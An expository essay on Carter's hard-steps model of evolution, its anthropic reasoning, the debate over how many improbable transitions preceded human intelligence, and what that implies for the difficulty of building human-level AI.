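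In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) compared the time evolution took to produce a scientific civilization on Earth, about 4 billion years, with the time the Sun can burn hydrogen steadily, about 10 billion years. He took the second as the length of the habitable window, the span during which a planet can support the life in question. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while stars last long because gravity is weak. Although these causes are unrelated, the two times differ by a factor of little more than two, and Carter thought this coincidence needed an explanation.

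Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if planets stayed habitable forever. This expected time could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about the same, or much longer. He set aside "about the same" in advance, because two unrelated quantities that could each have almost any size will rarely match. If the expected time were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Sun was young, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. If it is much longer, most planets never produce intelligent observers, and the few that do must produce them before their stars fail. We should then expect to arrive after a good part of the habitable period has passed, because a very early arrival would take even more luck. Carter concluded that the expected time is much longer than the Sun's lifetime, and that civilizations like ours are therefore exceedingly rare.

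When Carter presented the paper, the astronomer W. H. McCrea commented that evolution almost seemed to have to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that if stars burned forever, advanced life would eventually become far more common than it is now, and most of it would arise much later than we did. The argument doesn't require evolution to have foresight, because the end of the window only prevents the advanced life that would have arisen later.

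### How much of the conclusion comes from the prior?

Carter dismissed the middle case because he was reasoning from ignorance, with a prior that covered an enormous range of expected times. A small calculation separates the effect of this prior from the effect of the evidence. Suppose that intelligence depends on a single event with a constant chance per year, and that the expected time is equally likely to be any power of ten from a million years up to some limit. The window lasts 10^10 years, and we arrived after 4 × 10^9. The table gives the probability that the expected time is at least 10^11 years, ten times the window.

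| Upper limit of the prior | Before using our arrival date | After, under SSA | After, under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 years | 17% | 45% | 10% |
| 10^20 years | 67% | 89% | 11% |
| 10^100 years | 95% | 99% | 11% |

Our arrival date practically eliminates expected times of 100 million years or less, and it counts against a billion. But every expected time from 10 billion years upwards fits the date about equally well, because the rare successes are then about equally likely to come at any point in the window. Under SSA, the date raises the odds on a very long expected time only about fourfold in every row. The rest of the confidence in the last two rows comes from the prior, which included so many very long times. A biologist with good reasons to think evolution never needs more than about 100 billion years would end up close to even odds.

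Carter's conclusion does not follow under SIA, because fewer planets produce observers as the expected time grows. The most probable expected time is then 10 billion years, the coincidence Carter ruled out in advance. His argument therefore needs something like SSA. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter does describe us as a random sample from comparable intelligent observers at other times and places.

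### From one step to several

Carter calculated that in a population like ours, an advantage of only about 1% can produce major changes within a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years. Evolution on Earth therefore took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if strong selection had always pushed towards a creature like us. But selection favours whatever is useful in the present surroundings, which keep changing. Carter therefore treated each essential advance as waiting for a chance combination of circumstances. Eyes probably evolve fairly quickly, because even a crude light detector is useful almost everywhere. Wings take longer, because rudimentary wings are usually a burden. Freely turning wheels seem never to have evolved.

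A hard step is a necessary transition whose expected waiting time is much longer than the habitable window. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on the time available as well as on the step itself. Carter compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws and hard in a dozen.

Let λ be the chance per billion years that a hard step occurs, and let T be the length of the window in billions of years. The chance that the step occurs within the window is 1 − e^(−λT), which is very close to λT when λT is small. Now suppose that there are two hard steps, and that the second can occur only after the first. If the order did not matter, the chance of completing both would be about λ₁λ₂T². Half of these cases have the steps in the wrong order, which leaves λ₁λ₂T²/2. With n steps, only one of the n! possible orders is right, so

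P(all n steps within T) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

The chance of success is therefore proportional to Tⁿ. Doubling the window doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 64 if there are six.

The same formula holds for any earlier time t. Dividing the result for t by the result for T gives the share of successful planets that have finished by t, which is (t/T)ⁿ. The rates cancel, so for a given t and T this share depends only on the number of steps.

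The dates of the individual steps follow a similar rule. Among successful planets, every set of dates in the right order is about equally probable, so the dates behave like n points placed at random on a line of length T. These points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the gap before the first step and the gap after the last. No gap has any reason to be longer than another, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1). This gives

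average date of step r = rT/(n + 1)

average time left after the last step = T/(n + 1)

With four hard steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, for example, the steps occur on average at 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years, leaving 1.1 billion years after the last one. The steps on any single planet will rarely be this evenly spaced, because random points often fall close together. With four steps, the standard deviation of each gap is about 80% of its average length.

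### Five locks in an hour

Surprisingly, the model implies that hard steps take about the same time on successful planets, however much they differ in difficulty. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, explained this with an example. You have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. They have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before it. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and Hanson worked out how long each lock takes in those successful attempts.

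| Lock | Expected time | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left over | | 0.24 hours |

For people who finish within the hour, the easy locks take roughly their usual time. The locks with four and five dials each take about a quarter of an hour, even though the five-dial lock is ten times less likely to open within the hour. This is because either lock, if it opens at all, is about as likely to open in one minute as in another. The extra dial greatly reduces the number of people who finish, but it hardly affects how long the lock takes those who do.

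Two evolutionary steps with expected times of 30 billion and 30 trillion years would take about equally long on planets that completed both. We therefore cannot tell from the dates in Earth's history which of its hard steps was the hardest. Nor can we tell how unlikely Earth was to pass what Hanson calls discrete steps, which a planet either passes at the right moment or fails forever. For instance, if life needs an unusual kind of solar system, Earth passed that step when the solar system formed, and the dates of later steps would be the same however rare such systems are.

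Hanson (1998) argued in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that life's early appearance on Earth is weaker evidence that life starts easily than many people think. Because of the selection effect, a hard first step can also come early on a planet where all the later steps succeeded.

### A limit on number, but not on difficulty

If the habitable window lasts 5.5 billion years and we arrived after 4.4 billion, or 80% of it, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is 0.8ⁿ. The last column repeats the calculation for a window that stays open for 1.86 billion years after our arrival instead of 1.1 billion.

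| Number of hard steps | Average time left in a 5.5-billion-year window | Share finishing at least as early as we did | The same share if 1.86 billion years remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.4 billion years | 51% | 35% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% | 24% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 1% | 0.1% |

We can use Bayes' rule to compare these numbers by how likely each makes an arrival at about the 80% mark. For n steps, that probability is proportional to n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. It is highest for four or five steps, but only about twice as high as for one step and one and a half times as high as for ten. Our arrival date is therefore weak evidence for choosing among small numbers of steps. It is much stronger evidence against large numbers, since it is about seven times as likely with four steps as with twenty, and about 2,300 times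 as likely with four as with fifty.

These figures don't limit how hard any one step was. A step with an expected time of 10^12 years would produce the same spread of arrival dates as one with an expected time of 10^1000 years. Carter noted that even one hard step could make us the only civilization in our galaxy if its expected time were more than 10^10 times the Sun's lifetime.

Hard Intelligence, with its success rate of 1 in 10^1000, therefore fits our arrival date well if three or four steps account for all the improbability. It fits very badly if evolution had to pass 500 hard steps, each with a chance of 1 in 100, because fewer than one in 10^48 of the successful planets would evolve intelligence as early as ours did.

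The same reasoning counts against some long chains of easy steps. Suppose intelligence takes a thousand steps averaging 10 million years each, or 10 billion years in all. Each step is easy by the definition above, but very few planets would complete the chain in 5.5 billion years, and those that did would have on average only about 12 million years to spare. A thousand steps averaging 4.4 million years each would fit the date of our arrival. Carter dismissed this case as a coincidence, and only its low prior probability counts against it.

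This gives the evolutionary argument only limited support. Someone might doubt the non-hard premise because a human brain seems to require hundreds of separate inventions, each extremely lucky. The timing makes that account very improbable, and Shulman and Bostrom accordingly argue that luck cannot have sped up evolution evenly over hundreds or thousands of steps. But everything in the table is consistent with evolution having needed two or three extremely improbable inventions.

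### Estimates of the number of hard steps

If Earth's remaining habitable time is average for planets where intelligence evolves, the number of hard steps, n, equals the habitable time already elapsed divided by the time remaining. Estimates of n have therefore depended heavily on how long researchers expect Earth to stay habitable.

Carter assumed in 1983 that the window would stay open for about as long as it had already lasted, so he concluded that there were only one or two hard steps. This surprised him. In the fossil record, advances such as the placenta seemed to have appeared every hundred million years or so, which had led him to expect several tens of hard steps. He thought the window might close much sooner than the Sun's lifetime suggests, perhaps because of an unforeseen change in climate, or that most of these advances might be easy or unnecessary. He was inclined to think they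 were unnecessary, since he saw no obvious reason why a civilization could not arise among egg-laying animals.

Climate models have since supported a shorter window. The Sun brightens as it ages, and the warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Eventually either the heat or the lack of carbon dioxide kills land plants, and land animals die out with them. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) collects estimates of how long this will take. The earliest, by James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield in 1982, was only 100 million years. That figure would have given Carter about 45 hard steps, close to what he had originally expected. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated 900 million years, which suggests five steps, and most later estimates lie between 500 million and 1.3 billion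 years.

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson estimated from the fossil record that hard steps were typically 0.3 billion years apart, and put the total at roughly seven to nine steps. He then predicted that Earth's habitable window would close in about 0.3 billion years. Most of the climate models give a longer time, which counts against such a short interval. It counts less against the number of steps, because between 13% and 21% of planets that complete seven to nine steps in a 5.5-billion-year window would still have at least 1.1 billion years left.

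In 2007 Carter raised his estimate to probably between four and eight hard steps, because he accepted that only about a billion years remained in a window of six billion. Five steps fitted best if life began on Earth, and six if it began on Mars and reached Earth in meteorites. He added that two steps would be the better estimate if the remaining time turned out to be 2 billion years or more.

In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008), Watson also assumed that about a billion years remain. He estimated that there were fewer than ten hard steps, with four as his best guess. Seed Daily's *Is There Anybody Out There* (2008) lists his four probable steps as single-celled bacteria, complex cells, specialized cells that make complex organisms possible, and intelligent life with language.

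The newest climate results lower the estimated number of hard steps again. Graham and his co-authors used recent evidence that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed. If so, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even rises for a time, so plants may survive until the heat kills them, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. Those dates suggest two or three hard steps, and they note that a longer future may mean fewer steps. But under other assumptions about weathering, their estimates of how long plants have left go as low as 0.5 billion years, which suggests nine steps.

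In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) surveyed the published lists of hard steps and found that every estimate of their number after Carter's first was higher than two. They put the end of the window 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now, which means we arrived after 70 to 80% of it had passed. That timing is compatible with any number of hard steps from one to about ten.

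### Sequence, permanence and constant rates

The model assumes that hard steps occur in a fixed sequence, that each has a constant chance per year until it happens, and that each is permanent once it has happened. The fixed sequence is the least important assumption. If six steps could occur in any order, success would be 720 times as likely, but the dates would still be distributed like random points, and the average time left after the last step would be the same.

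Evolution may also have had more than one route to intelligence. *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes work by the statistician David Aldous that replaces the single sequence of steps with a branching tree of possible paths. At each branch, several processes compete, and the first to succeed determines which way evolution goes. Aldous found that the hard steps on the path taken still take similar amounts of time.

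The assumption that each step is permanent is more important. Suppose a new kind of organism usually dies out within 10 million years unless the next hard step follows. On a planet where intelligence evolves, the two steps will then usually occur within about 10 million years of each other. They affect the arrival date as if they were a single step, even though both were unlikely. A count of hard steps based on timing would therefore treat such a pair as one step. Mass extinctions make it doubtful that every advance was safe once it had appeared.

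We can also relax the assumption of constant rates to some extent. Carter thought it hardly worth refining, since the rates cancel out of the average dates and the random scatter is large. Aldous showed that hard steps still have similar durations if the chance of each one starts near zero and grows in proportion to the time spent waiting for it. But the chance of success is then proportional to T²ⁿ and the average time left is T/(2n + 1), so the arrival date that suggested four steps under constant rates now suggests two.

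The hard-steps model faces a greater difficulty if a step is impossible until the environment changes. Large animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of Earth's history the air contained too little of it. The time the environment took to change, rather than the improbability of the steps, could then explain the long delay, which Carter could not think of a reason for. Mills and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, in which there are no hard steps at all.

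## Whether Earth's history fits the hard-steps model

Researchers can test the hard-steps model against the dates of particular transitions as well as the date of our arrival. A 2021 statistical study of four transitions concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare.

### Four dates and a very wide prior

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates how long four transitions take on average: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. Earlier researchers had assumed that some steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In one version of the paper's calculation, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction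 1.2 billion years ago and intelligence roughly now.

They gave each step a constant chance per year and a log-uniform prior for its expected time. The prior ran from about five minutes, which they took as the doubling time of a fast bacterium, to 10^19 years. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all n steps occur before the window of length T closes:

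corrected likelihood = P(observed dates) / P(all n steps within T)

As the expected times all grow very long, both probabilities shrink toward zero at the same rate, so the corrected likelihood levels off at n!/Tⁿ. These dates, like the date of our arrival, are therefore strong evidence against steps that usually happen much faster than they did on Earth, but hardly any evidence against steps that usually take longer.

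The table gives the probability that intelligence has a better than 1% chance of evolving within the window, and the probability that it has a better than 1 in 10^12 chance.

| Steps included | Better than 1%, before using the dates | Better than 1%, after | Better than 1 in 10^12, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
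| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

Much of the drop from 18% to 0.03% comes from the shape of the prior, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Most of the prior's weight on success was on absurdly short expected times, such as an hour or a century, which the dates rule out. The remaining weight for a step like complex cells is spread almost evenly over the powers of ten from about a billion years to the upper limit. The middle of that range is around 10^14 years, or 20,000 times the habitable window. If the upper limit had been 10^29 years, the middle would have been around 10^19.

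Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that any upper limit is open to dispute, so they also calculated how low it would have to be to change the result. With three steps, the limit would have to be as low as about 40 billion years for there to be a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than 10% chance of evolving. For a 50% probability, it would have to be about 6 billion years, barely longer than the window itself. They consider such limits unrealistically low.

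They allow for enormous times on the grounds that a step may need a rare combination of parts. A protein of 300 amino acids could fold into more than 10^285 shapes, and a random search for the right one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences that do, but before life began there was no such selection. This argument is strongest for the origin of life, which the non-hard premise takes for granted. For later steps, it depends on more contested biology. For example, language might have required several genetic variants that were useless separately, or selection might have built it gradually, as it built the eye. Anyone who expects useful intermediate stages has a reason to accept a much lower limit, and that limit cannot be ruled out using the dates.

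The list of steps is also debatable. Mills and colleagues count sex as part of the origin of complex (eukaryotic) cells, because the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually. Combining the two steps removes the bottom row of the table, but the row above it is almost as pessimistic.

### Five steps without improbability

The reassessment by Mills and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, focuses on the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each is usually thought improbable because it seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognizable fossils. Or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from taking the step, either by filling the niche or by changing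 the environment.

The amoeba *Paulinella* illustrates how easily we could miss a lineage that independently repeated an evolutionary step. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from a bacterium that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely regarded this as unique. *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bodies from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If such a small group had died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have identified it as a second case.

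Mills and colleagues apply these ideas to each candidate:

- **The origin of life.** Life could have begun ten times or more with only one line surviving. Established organisms would have outcompeted newcomers, and oxygen later destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had started.
- **Photosynthesis.** The first oxygen-producing bacteria may have suppressed potential rivals. The step may also have had to wait for the oceans to cool, since these bacteria cannot grow above about 73°C. However, many climate modellers think the early oceans were already below 40°C, in which case something else, such as a shortage of land or fresh water, must explain the wait.
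- **Complex cells.** Other mergers between bacteria and archaea, the two kinds of simple cell, may have produced similar organisms that later died out. Complex cells probably needed oxygen at up to 0.4% of today's level, and the air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.
- **Animals.** At least four other groups, including land plants, evolved complex bodies. Animals are unusual in having cells that can swallow other cells. They need perhaps 0.1% to 1% of today's oxygen, but researchers disagree about whether the air reached that level just before animals appeared or hundreds of millions of years earlier.
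- ***Homo sapiens*.** People cannot live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so. Our ancestors may also have driven other humans, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction.

Oxygen explains some of these delays better than others. Oxygen levels were high enough for complex cells by about 2.2 billion years ago, but the oldest firm fossil evidence of these cells dates from about 1.65 billion years ago. The delay may be shorter, because the cells may have evolved before those fossils formed. It may also be longer, because the oldest fossils that clearly belong to the living group of eukaryotes are only a little over a billion years old. Either a different condition held complex cells back, or they took a long time to evolve after the conditions were right.

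If the window for human evolution opened 400 million years ago and stays open for another billion, humans arrived less than a third of the way through it. That isn't late, so Carter's puzzle disappears for this step. But a single hard step, if it happens, is about equally likely to happen at any point in its window, so the step could still have been extremely improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a similar model, in which land vertebrates could evolve only after oxygen was available, and intelligence only after land vertebrates. It still gave a probability of more than 60% that intelligence has less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving, though that figure depends on their very wide prior.

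The proposal also requires the environment to change reliably. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, an oxygen-rich atmosphere would probably have developed eventually. If it developed by luck, the hard steps would be geological. They present their proposal as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

### Hanson's two coincidences

Hanson responded in Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), where he divided the steps in life's history into four kinds:

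- An enabling step waits until some condition changes, such as the amount of oxygen in the air.
- A delay step takes a roughly fixed time.
- A repeated-trial step ("try-try") is a search with a constant chance of success per year. Hard steps are of this kind.
- A single-trial step ("try-once") is what he had earlier called a discrete step, which a planet has only one chance to pass.

Hanson grants that any of the known transitions could have been an enabling or a delay step, but he thinks their timing favors hard steps. The great transitions are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps produce both features automatically. Without them, he argues, it would be a remarkable coincidence for geological processes to produce this spacing and for the Sun to last about one more gap.

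Mills and colleagues report that the gaps between their five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, and they accept that this fits the hard-steps model. The gaps are actually more regular than the model predicts. With five hard steps, the standard deviation of a gap should be about 85% of its average length, but here it is roughly 25% to 50%. Four gaps are too few for this difference to mean much. It may arise because researchers have used even spacing to help decide which transitions belong on the list, so the list is partly a product of the theory.

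The time remaining is harder to explain away, because nobody chose it to fit the model. Mills and colleagues need Earth's oxygen to have risen over a period that happens to be comparable to the Sun's lifetime, unless the atmosphere's evolution is physically linked to the Sun's. The astrophysicist Mario Livio proposed such a link in 1999, involving the ozone layer. Mills and colleagues say nobody knows whether oxygen rose at a fast, typical or slow pace for a living planet. Hanson adds that a single hard step would be enough for Carter's reasoning to apply again, to whatever part of the window is left after the delays.

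### Improbable steps that the dates cannot reveal

Even if every date had an environmental explanation, intelligence could still be extremely improbable. Single-trial steps cannot be detected from the dates of later steps, whether the trial concerns the solar system or life itself. For example, perhaps only one living planet in a billion starts with a genetic system flexible enough to support complex organisms, and the others can never change theirs.

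Dead ends can make an improbable step look easy. Suppose that a useful step has a chance λ per year, while a lineage has a chance θ per year of becoming stuck in a state from which the step is no longer possible. Then

chance that the useful step comes first = λ / (λ + θ)

average wait when it does = 1 / (λ + θ)

If the useful step takes 10^12 years on average and the dead end takes 10 million, the step succeeds in only about 1 case in 100,000. When it does succeed, it takes about 10 million years on average, so observers in those cases would see that the step happened almost at once and might conclude that it was nearly inevitable.

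*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) found the same effect in simulations, and a similar one when catastrophes can undo a step. In one simulation, a planet needed six hard steps, each expected to take a thousand times as long as the planet would stay habitable. Frequent catastrophes could wipe out life until it had completed the third step. On planets that completed all six, the first three steps came close together, and the other three were spread evenly over the remaining time.

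This weakens one of Watson's arguments. He noted that replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code all appeared within the first few hundred million years, and inferred that at most one was a hard step. If early life was fragile until it had all three, they could all have been hard. The same reasoning applies to the last 550 million years, during which animals diversified, plants and vertebrates moved onto land, and large brains and language evolved. More complex life may be easier to wipe out, in which case a planet that reaches intelligence must pass the later steps more quickly.

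Catastrophes could also have delayed intelligence without any hard steps, an idea called neocatastrophism. Gamma-ray bursts, for example, might have repeatedly set life back across the galaxy until they became rarer. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall argue that this fits Earth's history poorly. The bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, but complex cells took well over a billion years to appear in the ocean. The fossil record also doesn't show that land animals repeatedly evolved brains close to human size and were then wiped out.

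Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest that the main obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, neither of which appears as a separate step in Hanson's nine-step list or among the five candidates. A code is useless without machinery to interpret it, yet the genetic code itself specifies the molecules that read it, so both must become established together. Language, they argue, poses a similar problem, because shared symbols require a level of cooperation that itself depends on shared symbols. A lineage that misses the narrow path to language may settle into a stable way of life without symbols. On this view a step is hard because few lineages find the path, not because it takes a long time, so its date would reveal little about its difficulty. The proposal is a conjecture supported by game theory, and it does not estimate how often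 lineages succeed.

### What life's early start shows

Life seems to have appeared within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded that this was strong evidence that life begins easily. Brewer and colleagues attribute much of the strength of that result to a prior that unintentionally favoured high rates of life beginning. Later analyses that gave equal prior weight to every order of magnitude of the rate found only weak evidence.

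Those later analyses used different likelihoods, and Brewer and colleagues show that the formulas are compatible. They differ in whether they treat the present date as evidence or as something already known. If λ is the rate at which life begins, t the time it took on Earth and T the length of the window, the version that uses both dates is

likelihood ∝ λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

As λ approaches zero, this approaches 1/T instead of zero, so an early start never rules out a very low rate. Full Indexical Conditioning adds a factor that rules out only rates so low that the universe would probably contain no life.

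This formula shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose life took 0.5 billion years to appear and the window lasts 5.5 billion. The best-fitting rate is then two origins per billion years, and it makes the observed date only about four times as probable as an extremely low rate does. If three hard steps had to follow, the selection effect favours an early start whatever the rate, and even the best-fitting rate makes the date only about 1.4 times as probable.

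Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that signs of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to show that life's origin is not extremely rare. Finding a second, unrelated form of life would also be enough. But evidence that the first complex cells appeared as early as 3 billion years ago would not rule out an expected time of more than a trillion years for that step. Finding that a step happened twice is usually far more informative than finding that it happened earlier than previously thought.

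### Evidence from other planets and the empty sky

Mills and colleagues expect telescopes to help decide between the models by measuring the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If life is hard to start, signs of it will be rare. If photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is the hard part, many planets will resemble the early Earth, with life but without much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, both kinds of atmosphere should be common, with more oxygen on older planets, and detectable signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. An oxygen-rich atmosphere would not by itself show that complex cells or intelligence had evolved. On Earth, researchers could look for extinct rivals of the supposedly unique lineages and determine when conditions first allowed each step.

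Red dwarfs provide a test of the hard-steps model. These small stars are more common than Sun-like stars and typically last about a trillion years. Since the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, a planet that stayed habitable for that long would be between 10^4 and 10^10 times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence, depending on the number of steps. Yet we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red-dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. If climate models show that these planets are hospitable, either the hard-steps model is wrong or we are very unusual observers. Brewer and colleagues conclude only that our location is evidence against red dwarfs hosting the large majority of observers, and this may be only because civilizations around Sun-like stars have larger populations.

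Hanson argues from the fact that we see no alien civilizations. He calls civilizations "grabby" if they have become visible from very far away, and in Overcoming Bias he estimates that they arise about once per million galaxies. For galaxies of 10^12 stars, that is one per 10^18 stars. Mills and colleagues expect civilizations like ours to be common. Hanson argues that their view therefore requires an extremely unlikely single-trial step between our present stage and visible expansion, which they do not discuss. He doubts that a hard repeated-trial step lies ahead, because he thinks that if we expand, we will probably begin in far less than a million years.

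Mills and colleagues note, on the wider puzzle of why we see no other civilizations, that astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky for signals. This may explain why nobody has detected a distant transmitter, but it does not explain why no expanding civilization reached Earth long ago. Kipping points out that a model published in 2021 depends on an assumption about evolution that Mills and colleagues have criticized. Because the model assumes hard steps, its estimate of how rare civilizations are is not independent evidence for them.

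Hanson's estimate, even if right, covers every obstacle from the formation of a suitable planet to expansion through space, while the non-hard premise is only about the obstacles between the first life and human-level intelligence.

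## Which evolutionary transitions matter for AI

Some obstacles between the first life and human-level intelligence have no counterpart in engineering. The evolution of photosynthesis may have needed extraordinary luck, for example, but engineers can run computers on existing electricity supplies. A hard evolutionary step raises the expected difficulty of AGI only if engineers must solve the same problem.

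To see how much this matters, split evolution's success rate on planets with life, p, into two factors. Let b be the chance that a planet passes all the steps that engineers can bypass, and c the chance that it then passes the rest:

p = b × c

If b is 1 in 10^12 and c is 1 in 10, intelligence arises on one living planet in ten trillion. The non-hard premise is then false, but evolution still has a 1 in 10 chance of solving the part of the problem that engineers face. If the two values are swapped, p stays the same, but evolution almost never solves that part. The argument from problem difficulty therefore needs only a reasonably large c, which is a weaker claim than the non-hard premise. The same is true of the argument from evolutionary algorithms, provided that the simulation starts after the steps that engineers can bypass.

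### Sorting the candidates

Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps. Only the origin of life and *Homo sapiens* appear on all eight. Complex cells appear on six, photosynthesis on five and animals on four. One list, by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, also includes the fermentation of glucose, the precursor of the eye and the internal skeleton. An AI developer doesn't need to reinvent any of these three. Carter's original candidates were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Mills and colleagues take the second to mean a change after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

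Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large part of all the selection on Earth may have gone into evolving the molecules that supply cells with energy. They also doubt that favourable geology or a lack of meteor impacts corresponds to any serious problem for AI designers. The table sorts the main candidate transitions by whether they matter for AI.

| Transition | What it gave evolution | What engineers start with | Must they solve it again? |
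|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Things that copy themselves and vary | Programs that computers can copy exactly | No |
| Photosynthesis | Abundant energy | Electricity | No |
| Complex cells | Room for larger genomes and bodies | Memory and processors | Probably not |
| Sex | New combinations of genes | Freedom to combine any designs | No |
| Multicellularity | Bodies with specialized parts | Many processors working together | No |
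| Neurons | Fast signals and adjustable connections | Simplified artificial neurons | Only if the simplification omits something essential |
| Learning rules | Improvement within a lifetime | Several effective training methods | At least partly |
| An extensible brain plan | Brains that gain new abilities as they grow | Networks that improve with size | Yes, though perhaps with a different design |
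| Language | Shared symbols and stored knowledge | Text that people have written | They need a system that can learn it |

It is unclear how hard it was for neurons to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems appear to have evolved only once, so the selection effect could conceal great difficulty. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but they might still miss something that matters. *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, by Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), gives two reasons to worry less. Current evidence suggests that nervous systems may have evolved at least twice, and most of the cellular machinery they depend on, such as the channels that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, existed before nerves did.

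### Five ways to organize a brain

The extensible brain plan is harder to assess. Shulman suggests that the common ancestor of today's intelligent animals may have had a brain that happened to be easy to build on. If most early brains on other planets were not, few of those planets would produce observers. Shulman and Bostrom add that a brain that is hard to build on could be one of the dead ends that the dates of evolutionary transitions on Earth don't reveal. This would be the case if the first workable nervous system usually appeared quickly and filled the niches in which a better design could have arisen. Engineers can also get stuck with a poor design, but they can more easily abandon it and try another.

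Barron and colleagues offer an account of how extensible brains could have evolved without foresight. They classify brains by how information flows through them and what memory is available to direct that flow, and they propose five major transitions:

- Decentralized: hydras and jellyfish have a net of nerves but no brain, and sensors act on nearby muscles.
- Centralized: in flatworms and nematodes, a brain gathers signals from the senses and sends out commands, mostly in one direction.
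- Recurrent: in insects, the output of one stage loops back to earlier stages. A signal can therefore stay active after its cause has gone, which makes new kinds of working memory possible.
- Laminated: vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, have several recurrent systems that run in parallel and interact. Because their pathways overlap, one can take on a new function while others continue the old one.
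- Reflective: the human brain can represent its own flow of control and change it to suit a task, somewhat as a program can rewrite its own code.

On this account, each change could have begun as a way to do the same work with fewer resources. A recurrent network, for example, can pass a signal through the same neurons several times, while a one-way network would need extra layers and more energy. The first animals with the new design may have had no new abilities, but their descendants could then evolve abilities that the older design would not have supported.

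This makes an extensible brain less mysterious, but it does not show that one was likely to evolve. Barron and colleagues say they are explaining how the transitions could have happened, and they do not estimate probabilities. The sequence gives engineers some encouragement, because they already build one-way, recurrent and parallel networks, and Barron and colleagues observe that any ordinary computer that stores its programs in memory can perform reflection in their sense. But computers had that capacity in the 1950s, when they were nowhere near human-level intelligence, so having all five kinds of organization cannot be enough to produce it.

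### Legg, Baum and the age of the relevant search

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2008 that the relevant part of evolution began with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. He acknowledged that without such adjustments, evolution's resources are far beyond anything engineers have. Shulman and Bostrom explain that starting with nervous systems greatly reduces the number of evolutionary experiments engineers would have to match. For every insect alive today, there are roughly 500 billion bacteria and other simple cells. If brains contain the important discoveries, we can ignore those cells and the billions of years when they were the only life.

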